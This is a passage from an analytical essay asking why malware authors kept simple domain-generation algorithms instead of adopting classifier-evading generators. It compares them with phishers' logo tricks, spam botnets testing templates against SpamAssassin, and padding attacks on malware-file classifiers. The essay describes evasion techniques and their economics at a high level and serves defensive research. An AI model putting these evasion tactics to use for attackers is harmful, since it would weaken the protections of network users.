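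That second kind of evidence is missing for the whole contest. The studies of real malware date the malware but not the deployment of classifiers, and a published detector is not necessarily in use. In *Down to earth! Guidelines for DGA-based Malware Detection*, Cebere, Flueren and colleagues (2024) examined 38 detection papers against nine assumptions on which their practical use depends, and found that most of the approaches operate "on a fragile basis". The criticism comes partly from Plohmann, a co-author who built the archive that many of the papers use. The study assesses detectors and can't replace a new count of generator types, but it casts doubt on whether malware authors faced many effective classifiers to react to.

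### Learned generators in malware

Neither HYDRAS nor the 2026 review identifies a confirmed case, meaning a malware sample in which analysts found a trained network or at least a table of letter statistics fitted to real names. In 2020, Sivaguru, Peck and colleagues knew of no malware that used CharBot, which is far easier to write than a neural generator.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because HYDRAS dates from 2020 and 2021 and the review left out reports on malware, so neither could show a learned generator in a family that analysts first described in 2025 or 2026. Language models have since made the programming and the training much easier, so a malware author who wanted such a generator would no longer need the expertise that DeepDGA required.

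The usual taxonomy has no category for learned generators, so it could also hide a simple case of malware using one. If malware used deception_dga, an analyst could reasonably classify it as "arithmetic", because deception_dga, like arithmetic generators, turns random numbers into characters. Anyone who took the program apart would easily see its table of letter pairs, but a count of types would not show it.

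### What an archive would miss

A generator that evades detection may never enter an archive. Simple generators would then dominate every count, however common the evasive ones were. How serious this objection is depends on how families get into the archive.

Most malware attracts attention by what it does. Ransomware reveals itself to its victims, banking malware empties accounts, and spam comes from identifiable machines. Once analysts have a sample, they can read the domain generator in its code, however plausible the generated names look. Suppobox, Matsnu and Gozi all entered DGArchive even though they generate ordinary-looking domain names.

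But the names did matter when Plohmann searched automatically for new generators. He started with 1.2 million sandbox runs, in which analysts run a suspicious program on an isolated machine and record what it does. The programs had looked up 959,607 different names. He discarded names on the Alexa list, on a list of his own or already in DGArchive. He scored the rest by letter sequences, entropy, length and whether the lookup had failed, and compared them with the patterns of known DGAs.

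A CharBot name would pass the first filter because it is not on the Alexa list, and its letter sequences and entropy would look normal. Only the failed lookups would look suspicious. If the operator had registered the first name on the list, a sandbox might record a single successful lookup, which looks the same as a hard-coded address. The search therefore favours generators that classifiers also catch. Discoveries made by name-only classifiers have the same bias. *Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers* reports that its detector could identify previously unknown DGAs in real traffic, which is useful, but it could only find DGAs whose names it recognised.

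A small calculation shows how strong the bias would have to be. Let $s$ be the true share of families with ordinary-looking names, and suppose that such a family is $r$ times as likely as any other to enter the archive. The share in the archive is then

$$\hat{s} = \frac{s\,r}{s\,r + (1 - s)}$$

Plohmann's archive had $\hat{s} = 3/40$, counting only the dictionary families. Solving for $r$ gives the following.

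| True share of families with ordinary-looking names | Chance of entering the archive, relative to other families |
|---|---|
| 7.5% | the same |
| 15% | about one half |
| 25% | about one quarter |
| 50% | about one twelfth |

A ratio of one half or even one quarter seems possible, given how the automatic search worked. One twelfth is hard to believe for malware that infects thousands of machines, because so many samples reach analysts by routes that don't involve domain names. Selection could therefore have hidden a doubling or tripling of the dictionary families' share in 2015, but probably not a majority. The calculation also leaves out chance, which matters with only three families. Analysts may never obtain a sample of espionage malware that has only a handful of victims, so the archives are a poor guide to what its authors do.

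### Names registered in bulk

Generated names have also looked more sophisticated since 2023 because of a separate practice, which Infoblox, a company that sells DNS security, first described that October and calls registered DGAs. The operator of a registered DGA generates names on their own computer and registers all of them, for use in scams or phishing as well as malware. The two practices have little in common beyond using an algorithm to make domain names.

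| | DGA in malware | Registered DGA |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the algorithm | Every infected machine and the operator | Only the operator |
| How many names the operator registers | A few | All of them |
| Failed lookups | Often many | None are needed |
| How defenders can learn the algorithm | By taking the malware apart | Only by guessing from the registered names |
| Who has to find the name convincing | Nobody | Often the victim |

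The operator of a registered DGA can change the algorithm overnight, because no infected machine depends on it. They can also discard bad names by hand. Every name costs a registration fee, so they have little reason to produce lists as long as Conficker's.

In *Gravity Falls*, Wong and Hastings (2026) followed what they believe is one group that sent fraudulent text messages to people in the United States from 2022 to 2025. The group's domain names changed every year.

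| Year | Names | Purpose of the messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Short strings of random letters | A fake CAPTCHA page, probably to find out who would respond |
| 2023 | Two dictionary words joined together | The same |
| 2024 | Delivery companies and parcels, often with a random ending | Stealing passwords and identities |
| 2025 | Road tolls, fines and government offices, often with a random ending | Collecting invented fees |

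Wong and Hastings tested four detectors on 3,000 domains from each year. Two used simple rules based on entropy and similar statistics, and two used neural networks, one of them an LSTM. The detectors did best on the random strings of 2022 and worse on the words and themed names that followed. Detection rates were low for many combinations of detector and year.

The changing purpose of the messages explains the group's later names at least as well as an attempt to evade detectors does. A demand for an unpaid toll needs a link that looks like a toll company's, whether or not a classifier would flag it. The messages also went to private phones, which are usually outside the corporate networks where such classifiers run. Wong and Hastings do find one likely reaction to a defence. After Apple disabled links in iMessages from unknown senders until the recipient replied, the group apparently began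 trying to get people to reply.

The study's collection began with messages sent to the researchers and to volunteers, which is an advantage because a name did not have to look suspicious to be included. But Wong and Hastings never saw the generator and inferred its rules from the names. They also attribute all four years to one group because of shared habits, such as reused web addresses and similar wording.

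Registered DGAs show that criminals can produce convincing domain names in bulk when victims have to read them. Adding these names to the malware figures would create an apparent shift towards names made of words, but that shift would have little to do with classifiers.

### Operators against takedowns

Malware authors reacted to blocking and seizure. Antonakakis and colleagues describe DGAs as the botnet operators' response to blocklists. Ollmann, of the security company Damballa, gave a similar account in 2012, reporting that DGAs were becoming a standard feature of do-it-yourself malware kits, whose buyers adjusted the algorithm to their own needs, and that newer malware built on the lessons of families such as Conficker. Damballa sold botnet detection, so it had an interest in describing older defences as failing, but the history of individual botnets supports his account.

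Conficker is the clearest case of an arms race between malware authors and defenders. Variant C appeared so soon after the registries met in Atlanta that its author may have started work on it before the meeting, but defenders were already buying up the worm's domain names by then. Variant C's much longer lists of names were aimed at that method, and the defenders changed their methods in response.

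Two other botnets from the same period are less clear examples of an arms race. Defenders shut down Srizbi's servers in November 2008, but its operator regained control through the domain generator. The generator must already have been in the malware, so it was a precaution against a takedown rather than a response to one. Researchers used Torpig's generator to take over the botnet themselves. Of his 40 families, Plohmann lists only Torpig and Bedep as having seeds that nobody can know in advance. An unpredictable seed prevents this kind of takeover, but he does not say in his slides whether Torpig's author introduced it before or after the researchers took over the botnet.

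Even against takedowns, most malware authors did less than they could have. In 22 of the 40 families, the names depend on the date in a predictable way, as Conficker's did. In another 16, the names do not depend on the date, so each seed gives one fixed list. A defender who recovers the seed can block every name the malware will use until the operator changes it. Most of the 40 families appeared in 2013 or later, at least four years after Conficker's opponents showed that they could compute and block a worm's entire list.

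## Why most malware kept simple generators

By 2019, malware authors could copy an evasive generator from a research paper. CharBot needs no training and no knowledge of the detector, and Peck and colleagues called it "an ideal DGA for use in malware in the wild". The only obstacle they identified was its size, which they dismissed partly because the malware could download its list of popular domains instead of carrying it. (Every bot would need the same version of the list to compute the same names.) Yet the datasets and reviews of malware contain no confirmed case of a criminal using CharBot or anything like it. They probably omit some evasive generators, but hardly enough to hide a general move to them.

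Malware's lack of neural generators is unsurprising, because they are large and hard to build. It is harder to see why malware writers who already had a short program for generating random letters did not replace it with another short program that produces domain names that classifiers miss.

### When switching pays

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, describe attackers as people who try to evade a detector only if they expect the benefit to exceed the cost. Applied to DGAs, this gives a simple decision rule. An author switches to an evasive generator if

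$$q \times d \times \Delta \times V > C$$

Here $q$ is the share of victims behind a name-only classifier that blocks the names it flags, $d$ the share of the botnet's value that depends on the DGA, $\Delta$ the fall in the share of names blocked, $V$ the botnet's value and $C$ the cost of switching.

Suppose, for illustration, that a botnet is worth $100,000 to its operator and that 10% of that value depends on the DGA. Suppose also that classifiers that block generated domains protect 5% of the botnet's victims, and that a new generator would cut the share of names they block from 90% to 10%. Switching would then gain the operator 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.8 × $100,000, or $400. The next table shows the gain under other assumed values.

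| Change to the example | Gain from switching |
|---|---|
| None | $400 |
| Classifiers protect 50% of victims | $4,000 |
| The whole botnet depends on the DGA | $4,000 |
| The botnet is worth $1 million | $4,000 |
| The new generator evades perfectly ($\Delta$ = 1) | $500 |
| Classifiers protect 50% of victims and the whole botnet depends on the DGA | $40,000 |

Researchers worked on $\Delta$, the one term that had little room to grow. In Peck and colleagues' tests, the LSTM trained on Alexa names flagged 97% of ordinary malware names and 6% of CharBot's, which implies a $\Delta$ of 0.91. For the LSTM trained on real traffic, $\Delta$ was 0.67. After the defender retrained on CharBot, these values fell to 0.40 and 0.30, which would roughly halve the attacker's gain. A still more evasive generator would have added very little to that gain, whereas a change in how many networks used classifiers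 could have multiplied it by ten.

Switching costs more for an existing botnet than for a new malware family. An afternoon of programming at $50 an hour comes to about $200, so the author of a new family should choose CharBot even in the $400 example. The operator of an existing botnet must also test the new generator, send out an update and register names from both the old and new lists for a while. If this costs $2,000, switching pays only when classifiers protect more than 25% of victims, compared with 2.5% for a new family. It is therefore harder to explain why new families use simple generators than why existing botnets keep them.

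An operator can also sometimes get much of CharBot's benefit from an existing generator, by registering a name that detectors miss. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the Alexa-trained LSTM missed 3.2% of ordinary malware names, or about eight in a daily list of 250. An operator could try to pick one of these with a home-made classifier. This fails for families whose names are nearly all easy to detect, and the bots may still raise an alarm by looking up flagged names before they reach the registered one.

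### Phishers do evade learned detectors

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* was co-written by Hyrum Anderson, who had worked on both the LSTM detector and DeepDGA. The claim in its title would explain why malware has nothing like MaskDGA, which uses gradients to choose which characters to change. It doesn't explain the absence of CharBot, which computes no gradients and is just the kind of simple trick that the paper describes attackers using.

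Their best evidence comes from phishing, in which criminals imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A security company gave them the July 2022 logs of its commercial detector, a set of image classifiers that examine logos, login forms and the general look of a page. The detector passes pages it is unsure about to human analysts, and these included 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most popular targets. Two of the authors worked through about 4,600 of them until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion.

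The phishers had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, changed the style of the company's name, or left out the name or the logo. The counts for each trick add up to 147, so some pages combined several. Phishers have used similar tricks against text recognition for decades.

This is good evidence that criminals evade learned detectors by simple means, but weaker evidence that they use nothing else. All the pages came from the set that the detector could not classify with confidence. If a gradient-based attack had caused the detector to classify a page as harmless with high confidence, that page would not have been in the set. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that a finished page doesn't show how its maker arrived at it. They searched a public database of over 1,600 AI failures and found two reports under "evasion" and six under "adversarial machine learning". Victims seldom know how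 an attacker chose an input, so one would expect few reports whether or not attackers use gradients. On their 2023 conference poster, Apruzzese and colleagues allow that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

Later work on network intrusion detectors has not settled the matter. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both cite Apruzzese and co-authors for the lack of known cases, so they do not independently confirm it. The 2026 paper does give reasons to expect few cases: outsiders cannot see a deployed detector's gradients, and its operators do not let them query it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes and keep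 the ones that work. This way of searching for the detector's weaknesses does not require gradients.

A 2021 competition gives some idea of how much work such a search takes. Contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them, and four teams succeeded completely. The winning pair needed only 320 queries to the detectors but finished on the last day. A single person in third place used 608 queries and finished on day 12, while the fourth-place team made 9,982 queries, apparently by an automated method that took little human work. The winners deliberately waited to see how others did, so their finishing date overstates their work, but query counts are still a poor measure of effort. Contestants also got a score for every attempt, which a botnet operator does not.

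Academic work seldom measures human labour. Of 88 papers on attacking and defending machine learning, published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 27% do not mention economics. According to conference slides by Apruzzese and colleagues, only three give a cost in dollars, and none counts people's time. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that optimising an adversarial example takes little work compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks with "no obvious watermarks". CharBot has a watermark of sorts, because each of its names is two characters away from one of 10,000 fixed names. An author who wanted the evasion to last would have to do more than an afternoon's work.

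The decision rule helps explain why phishers bothered with evasion and malware authors apparently did not. A phishing page earns nothing from a victim whose software blocks it, so $d$ is 1. Suppose a campaign is worth $10,000, half the victims use a detector, and blurring a logo lowers the share of those victims whose detector blocks the page by 0.3. The blurring takes a few minutes and gains the phisher $1,500. That is nearly four times the gain for the botnet in the example, from a campaign worth a tenth as much.

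### Did many networks block names on this basis?

The simplest explanation is that $q$ was small. False alarms made it risky to block names automatically, and Cebere and colleagues doubted that most published detectors would work in practice. Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez reviewed 32 studies, and only 13 explicitly address the conditions of deployment.

But some products did judge domains by name. Peck and colleagues chose their false positive rate of 0.1% because real-world models often use it. Two of the researchers worked at Infoblox, and one of their two sets of benign names came from a stream of 10 to 12 billion DNS queries a day from internet providers, schools and businesses. If a company with that much traffic turned on blocking for all its customers, $q$ could rise sharply for many botnets at once. However, the size of the stream doesn't measure how much anyone blocked, and security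 companies rarely publish that.

Defenders who used a classifier probably had other defences too. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook filters spam in four layers, which look in turn for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and forbidden content. Deep learning matters most in the last layer, which most attacks never reach. A picture that could fool the image classifier is useless to a spammer whose account has already been blocked. A bot with a harmless-looking name may still be caught by a blocklist, a reputation system or an alarm about failed lookups. If these other defences stop 60% of the bots that CharBot gets past the classifier, the $400 gain falls to $160.

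Malware authors may also have misjudged $q$. A spammer whom Facebook blocks usually cannot tell which layer was responsible, and a botnet operator knows even less. When a bot stops connecting, the machine's owner may have cleaned it or switched it off, or the network may have blocked the domain because it was on a blocklist. An operator who attributes these losses to ordinary clean-up has no reason to change the generator, even if classifiers are causing many of them.

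### The DGA as a fallback

If a botnet usually reaches its operator by some other route, blocking its generated domains does the operator little harm, and $d$ is small. In Plohmann's 2015 data, however, only 12 of the 40 families clearly had another route. Unless those 12 families controlled most of the infected machines, the fallback explanation does not fit the period when malware authors first faced neural detectors. It may fit later malware better, since malware changes quickly.

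A DGA can be essential even as a fallback. Srizbi's operator used one to regain control of the botnet after losing its servers in 2008. Suppose an operator has a one-in-ten chance of losing the main servers during the year, after which everything depends on generated names. On average $d$ is 0.1, as in the example, but after the takedown it is 1. By then the operator has lost contact with most of the bots and can't install a better generator on them. A careful operator would therefore choose the fallback's generator as if the whole botnet depended on it, but careless operators wouldn't think about it until they needed it.

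### Random names were good enough

Malware authors adopted DGAs because defenders seize servers and block domains. To keep operating, they need many possible names and the ability to register another quickly. The spelling of the names makes no difference, because a registry can block wixipe4ia.net as easily as wjotg.com. An arithmetic generator therefore already met their needs.

This fits what is known of Conficker. When defenders began registering its names, its author added more names and more endings but kept the names random. However, CharBot works equally well against takedowns, so an author starting from nothing could have had protection against both takedowns and classifiers for about the same effort. Random names would have been good enough to keep malware authors from looking for something better only if classifiers were not doing noticeable damage. The explanation therefore depends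 on $q$ being small, or on malware authors believing it was.

### Collisions with real domains

A generator that imitates ordinary names will sometimes produce one that somebody already owns, but this happens too rarely to be a good reason to prefer random letters. None of the 500 CharBot names that Peck and colleagues looked up had an owner, and even deception_dga's collision rate of 1.2% would leave about 988 free names in a daily list of 1,000.

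Collisions may be a bigger problem for generators that join two short words and add .com, since people register such names themselves. Only a quarter of the studies in the review by Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez report a collision rate. But the measurements for CharBot rule out collisions as the explanation in its case. A malware author might have feared collisions without testing for them, but a test takes a few minutes, and an author who wants to register names has to check them anyway.

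### Analysts can compute the list anyway

Once analysts have reverse-engineered a generator and know its seed, they can list its future names, no matter what the names look like. Peck and colleagues got the malicious names for their experiments from a company that collects them this way. Against a network that blocks the names on such a list, CharBot is no better than a generator that produces random letters.

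The gain from evasion then lasts only until analysts publish the list of names. If the botnet in the example runs for a year and the list comes out after two weeks, the gain drops from $400 to about $15. This estimate assumes that the botnet earns its money evenly over the year, though many campaigns earn most of it in the first days. It also assumes that networks with a classifier use the list too, which seems likely, since both usually come from a security company.

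A better generator is more useful if the operator often switches seeds, or if nobody can know them in advance. An operator who worried about lists could take the seed from something unpredictable, such as an exchange rate, and CharBot would then be more useful because a classifier would be one of the few defences left. Yet Plohmann knew of only two families in 40 with unpredictable seeds. Either most malware authors could tolerate analysts computing their lists, or they disliked that an unpredictable seed also prevents the operator from registering names ahead of time. Published lists can explain why a better generator was worth little to some botnets. They explain less well why so few malware authors tried one, because malware authors did so little to stop analysts from computing the lists.

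### Old code

Malware authors copy from each other and from their own earlier work. Seven of the malware families Plohmann studied omit one letter of the alphabet from their domains, an oddity that probably did not arise seven times independently. Ollmann described kits whose buyers adjusted a ready-made DGA. Operators also changed seeds far more often than generators, evidently because a number is easier to change than a program.

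Copying a generator saves an afternoon's work, which would not have put anyone off writing an evasive one worth $40,000. The saving can decide the matter only when the gain from evasion is already small, as in the $400 example. Habit doesn't explain the choice either, because people who copy code still rewrite it when they see a reason to. Conficker's author rewrote its generator within weeks of defenders starting to register its names, and Nymaim's author replaced random letters with words.

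If malware authors reuse old code and rarely write generators, a single evasive generator in a popular kit could spread to many families with no further work. Code reuse would then keep CharBot in circulation, as it did the arithmetic generators. This apparently did not happen, which suggests that kit buyers were not asking for CharBot or that the kits' authors did not know of it.

### Other ways to reach the bots

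Some malware authors may have solved the problem by relying less on generated names or by hiding the lookups, but an archive of DGAs cannot show how many did.

| Alternative | How a bot gets instructions | A drawback for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate web service | It reads a post, profile or file on a site that the network allows | The site can delete the account |
| Peer-to-peer network | Other bots pass the instructions on | Researchers can join the network and map it |
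| Blockchain | It reads a server address that the operator has written into a public transaction | The bot must reach a computer that holds the blockchain, and a network may block this |
| Encrypted lookups | It looks up generated domains through an outside DNS service, over an encrypted connection | A network may block the service |

The first three reduce $d$ because fewer instructions depend on the DGA. With encrypted lookups, the malware keeps its old generator but reduces $q$ by hiding the names from a classifier on the local network.

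Apruzzese and colleagues say on their slides that a real attacker picks the cheaper strategy for reaching a goal. The decision rule should therefore require a new generator to beat the alternatives as well as earn more than it costs. CharBot helps only against name-only classifiers, while a channel through a popular website also survives the seizure of domains and the publication of lists. Suppose that takedowns cost the botnet in the example another $3,000 a year and that such a channel avoids both losses, making it worth $3,400. If it costs $1,000 to build, the author gains $2,400, compared with $200 from CharBot. An author under pressure from classifiers might therefore skip better generators.

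It is hard to tell from research on DGAs how often malware used other channels instead. DGArchive and HYDRAS include only families that have a DGA, so they leave out malware that went straight to a web service. The review by Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez does not help either, because it covers only papers about generating or resisting evasive names. DGArchive's growth to 148 families by 2024 shows that DGAs had not died out, but not whether their share of all malware rose or fell. Measuring substitution would require sampling new malware each year, with or without a DGA, and counting which channels it uses and which it tries first.

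The timing suggests that classifiers did not start the trend. Conficker C's bots could already pass files to one another in 2009, seven years before the first neural detector, when the pressure came from registries and blocked names. Substitution alone could explain a decline in the number of DGAs, but not why a family that still has one would use random letters rather than CharBot. It explains that choice only when combined with the fallback explanation. The malware author moves the important traffic elsewhere and then has no reason to improve a DGA that now serves as a spare.

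### Telling the explanations apart

The evidence best supports a combination of two explanations: random names already did what malware authors needed, and classifiers blocked too few victims to give them a reason to change. This fits the contrast between phishers and malware authors, and the few known cases in which malware authors did change their generators. It is still an inference, because nobody has published how many infected machines were behind a classifier that blocked names. Published lists probably further reduced the gain from changing generators. The fallback explanation does not fit most of the families of 2015, and collisions do not explain why malware authors neglected CharBot.

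An old, unchanged generator in an archive is consistent with three explanations. Classifiers may have blocked few infected machines, malware authors may not have noticed that classifiers were blocking many, or they may have noticed but found the old code too much trouble to replace. Counting more malware families cannot show which explanation applies.

A large DNS provider could help by publishing the date it began blocking names that a classifier flagged. Researchers could then compare malware families that have many victims among its customers with families that have few. If the first group changed its generators within months and the second did not, low blocking was the main reason for the earlier lack of interest in better generators. If many infected machines lost contact and nobody changed anything, the cause would more likely be ignorance or inertia. To distinguish between those two,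 the provider would have to start blocking some time before announcing it, because the announcement would itself alert malware authors. A change that came only after the announcement would point to ignorance.

Language models have made it much easier to write and adapt a short program, which provides a way to test whether inertia kept malware authors using simple generators. If effort was the obstacle, families first seen since about 2024 should use a wider range of generators, even on networks where blocking has not increased. If the gain from a more complex generator was too small, easier programming will change the choice only for authors who already found it almost worth the effort, and most new families will go on generating random letters.

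Substitution would show up in successive versions of the same malware. An author replacing the generator would add another channel, make the malware try it before the generated names, and perhaps later delete the generator. Analysts already take such versions apart, so the information is scattered across their reports. The order of events matters most, because a web-service channel that appeared before any classifier blocked the family's names cannot have been a response to the blocking.

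The most direct evidence would be malware authors' own words in seized chat logs, comments in leaked source code or advertisements for malware kits. An advertisement promising names that get past AI detectors would show that sellers expected customers to care. Chat logs in which an operator complains about lost bots and discusses possible causes would show what the operator believed $q$ to be, which no malware sample can show.

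## What one contest can show about another

Domain classifiers failed in the laboratory, and malware authors mostly left them alone. Someone might therefore expect other detectors that fail in the laboratory to do no worse in practice than domain classifiers did. That would be an argument from precedent, which uses an earlier case as evidence about a later one because the two are alike. If two contests have the same features, the later one will probably have the same outcome as the earlier one.

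An argument from one contest to another is strong when the features they share are the ones that produced the outcome. Phishers and malware authors both faced learned detectors, but phishers blurred logos while malware authors kept using random letters, so facing a learned detector evidently doesn't by itself determine whether attackers adapt. A single contest can't show which of its features produced the outcome. Fifty more malware families would add little, because their authors worked under much the same conditions. A contest that differs from this one in a known way is more informative.

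### Two readings of the record

The reassuring reading has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers evaded the detectors easily.
2. Most malware authors did not bother to.
3. Attackers elsewhere will behave as malware authors did.
4. A detector's weakness in the laboratory therefore predicts little harm.

It is fairly safe to say that researchers evaded name-only classifiers easily and that most malware authors did not bother to, at least until about 2021.

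The premise about attackers elsewhere has much less support. The DGA record contains no evidence for it, and the phishers are a counterexample. The conclusion also equates a lack of evasion with a lack of harm. If classifiers protected only 5% of a botnet's victims, malware with random names did nearly all the damage it would have done without classifiers, and its authors didn't change their generators because the defence achieved so little. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a forum post, similarly objects that the number of deaths in war does not measure how easy attack is relative to defence.

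The warning reading starts from the same behaviour and explains it differently:

1. The detectors hardly hindered malware authors.
2. Malware authors did not bother to evade them for that reason.
3. Attackers adapt once a detector does hinder them.
4. A weakness in the laboratory will therefore matter as soon as the detector does.

It is uncertain how little the detectors hindered malware authors, who may also have had other reasons to leave their generators alone.

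The premise that attackers adapt risks being true by definition, because if they don't change their methods, one can always say that the detector did not matter yet. A fair test needs a measure of the pressure on attackers that does not depend on their response, such as the share of victims that the detector protects. Attackers under pressure may also move to another channel or give up, and defenders can respond in turn. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, another forum post, gives the example of accurate long-range rifles. Anyone who predicted that these rifles would lead to many more presidential assassinations would have extrapolated the assassins' abilities while assuming that the president's guards would change nothing.

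The two readings disagree about what attackers do when a detector blocks a large part of their business. The DGA record has no well-documented case of this, but the histories of spam filters and antivirus software include some.

### What transfer depends on

Five features seem to govern how far a result carries over from one contest to another.

| Feature | Generated domains | Spam | Malware files |
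|---|---|---|---|
| How freely the attacker can vary what the detector reads | Almost without limit | The message must still persuade | The program must still run |
| How fast the attacker learns whether a move worked | Slowly, since a bot can fall silent for many reasons | Before sending, with a copy of the filter | Before release, with a copy of the product |
| Who bears the cost of a false alarm | Analysts, and users who lose a website | The recipient of a lost message | The user of a blocked program |
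| Substitutes | Web services, peer-to-peer networks | Pictures in place of text | Other ways into the machine, such as stolen passwords |
| Shared tools | Kits and copied code | Rented botnets | Programs that disguise malware |

The attacker's freedom and speed of learning determine how much effort each attempt at evasion takes. False alarms limit how strictly defenders are willing to set the detector, and so how much pressure it puts on the attacker. A good substitute for the detected method lets the attacker stop trying to evade the detector. Shared tools spread one person's adaptation to every customer.

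The DGA case is extreme on the first of these. A generated domain only has to be valid, unregistered and computable by both the bot and its operator. It doesn't have to convince a victim or run as code. Letters and digits alone allow about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ twelve-character names, and almost none of them are registered.

### Spam: the message must still persuade

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows how it works. If $x$ is the spammer's original message and $x'$ the cheapest altered version that the filter accepts, the spammer sends

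$$A(x) = \begin{cases} x' & \text{if the filter flags } x \text{ and } W(x,x') < \Delta U \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $W$ is the cost of the alteration and $\Delta U$ the gain from getting the message through. The spammer leaves a message unchanged either because it already gets through or because disguising it costs too much. Someone who sees only the unchanged message can't tell which. An unchanged domain generator is ambiguous in the same way, and the two readings resolve the ambiguity differently.

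The cost $W$ includes lost persuasion. As Dalvi and colleagues point out, a spammer will not alter an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. In their tests, on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list, the spammer could add up to 20 innocent words to a message or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. The ordinary filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. A second filter allowed for the spammer's best move.

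| Spammer's move | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the second filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 of 481 | – |
| Add innocent words | 481 | 93 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every message past the filter. Requiring the spammer to keep roughly the same meaning let the filter catch only 73 more messages, so the need to persuade constrained the spammer less than one might expect. The second filter's recovery is a best case, because it was built with exact knowledge of the spammer's costs and method.

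When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep playing, neither settled on a fixed strategy. The filter began to treat the words the spammer added as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and after a while they no longer counted against a message.

The experiment also shows how a defender's effort to avoid false alarms helps the attacker. Dalvi and colleagues at first counted the loss of a legitimate message as ten times as bad as the delivery of a spam message. When they raised this to a thousand times, the ordinary filter missed 165 spam messages instead of 94, even though the spammer had not altered any of them.

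### How real spammers responded to filters

By 2004, according to Dalvi and colleagues, spammers were already adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation, and they changed tricks when filters caught up. Dalvi and colleagues give this as background in their introduction, without measurements. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) took some measurements in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, running six releases of SpamAssassin, a free and widely used filter, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The messages came from spam traps, addresses that exist only to collect spam, so a message did not have to look suspicious to be included. This avoids much of the bias in malware archives.

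Each release of SpamAssassin contains hundreds of hand-written rules for detecting particular tricks. For five of the six releases, the new rules matched fewer and fewer messages after the release date; the sixth was too recent to judge. Some tricks nearly vanished. An invalid form of message identifier appeared in 23% of spam before a July 2003 rule targeted it and in 1% afterwards. Subject lines in capitals fell from 13% to 1% after October 2002.

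The timing suggests that spammers were reacting, but part of the decline would have happened anyway. Developers write rules for tricks that are popular at the time, and a trick at its most popular usually declines. HTML obfuscation, which hides words in a web page's formatting code, shows how hard it is to establish why a trick declined. Guerra and colleagues credit detection, but by their own account the decline began at the end of 2003, and SpamAssassin's first rules against it came out in June 2004. Other filters may have caught it sooner, or spammers may have moved on for another reason.

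Some tricks became more common after detection. The share of spam with illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5%. Five of the ten persistent tricks that Guerra and colleagues list concern the greeting a sending machine uses to identify itself to a mail server. A spammer can rewrite a message in minutes, but hiding that it comes from an infected home computer is probably harder. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, also looked for extinction and persistence in 169,274 messages collected over five years.

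Many spammers did not keep up. In 2010, all six releases could still catch about a fifth of spam fairly well. Guerra and colleagues conclude that a filter faces many opponents at different stages of development, so old rules remain useful. Neglect like that found among malware authors was therefore common among spammers too, though other spammers actively evaded detection.

Seized servers give the most direct evidence of intent. *The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, describes 16 servers the team obtained in August 2010. They had been used to run Cutwail, a botnet that sent spam for paying clients. Each control server had its own copy of the spam filter SpamAssassin. Cutwail's software automatically ran every new message template through the filter, and the client could adjust the template until it passed. The spammers didn't need a learned network or guesses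 about the filter's rules, because the rules were freely available.

Cutwail's developers had to build the filter test only once, and every client who rented the system could then use it. One client ran at least eight copies of the system. The servers recorded 87.7 billion delivered messages in less than four weeks, so a few minutes of work on a template added almost no time per message.

The operators of Storm, an earlier botnet, also tested their templates. Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm between November 2007 and February 2008, and reported in *On the Spam Campaign Trail* that they had found test campaigns and email accounts for checking that new templates got past filters. They also recorded about 23,000 different templates, far more than there were campaigns, and took this as a sign of constant tuning. Storm's bots fetched new templates along with their lists of addresses,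 so its operators could change the wording without updating the malware, whereas changing a domain generator requires an update.

Spammers could also replace wording with pictures. A picture of a sales pitch still persuades a person, but a filter that reads only text cannot read it. Kaspersky, a security company, singled out graphics as a mark of spam in 2006. Images whose subject the researchers could not identify made up 39% of Storm's templates from the following two years.

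Most of this evidence concerns hand-written rules, which a spammer can read and avoid one at a time. It is still strong evidence against the reassuring reading, because filters could stop spam from reaching customers and at least some spammers made evasion a routine part of producing it.

### Malware files: the program must still run

Antivirus software increasingly uses classifiers to check program files without running them. An attacker can't change a program file as freely as a domain name, because a wrong byte may stop the program from working. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (Li, 2024) describes two ways around this. The attacker can make deeper changes and test that the program still runs, or can change only parts of the file that have no function, such as extra bytes at the end. The second method takes less work but is weaker.

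An attack that takes little effort can still be very effective. COPYCAT, an attack in Li's survey, placed data in parts of the file that never run, and a classifier then mislabelled 98.9% of Windows samples and 96.5% of samples for internet-connected devices. All the altered files still worked. The classifier treats a file as a picture and may be unusually sensitive to added data.

The need to keep the program running protects the defender only if the detector reads the parts of the file that make it run. If the detector also reads idle parts, the attacker can fill them with almost anything and has nearly as much freedom as the author of a DGA. Adding harmless text there is much like adding harmless words to a spam message.

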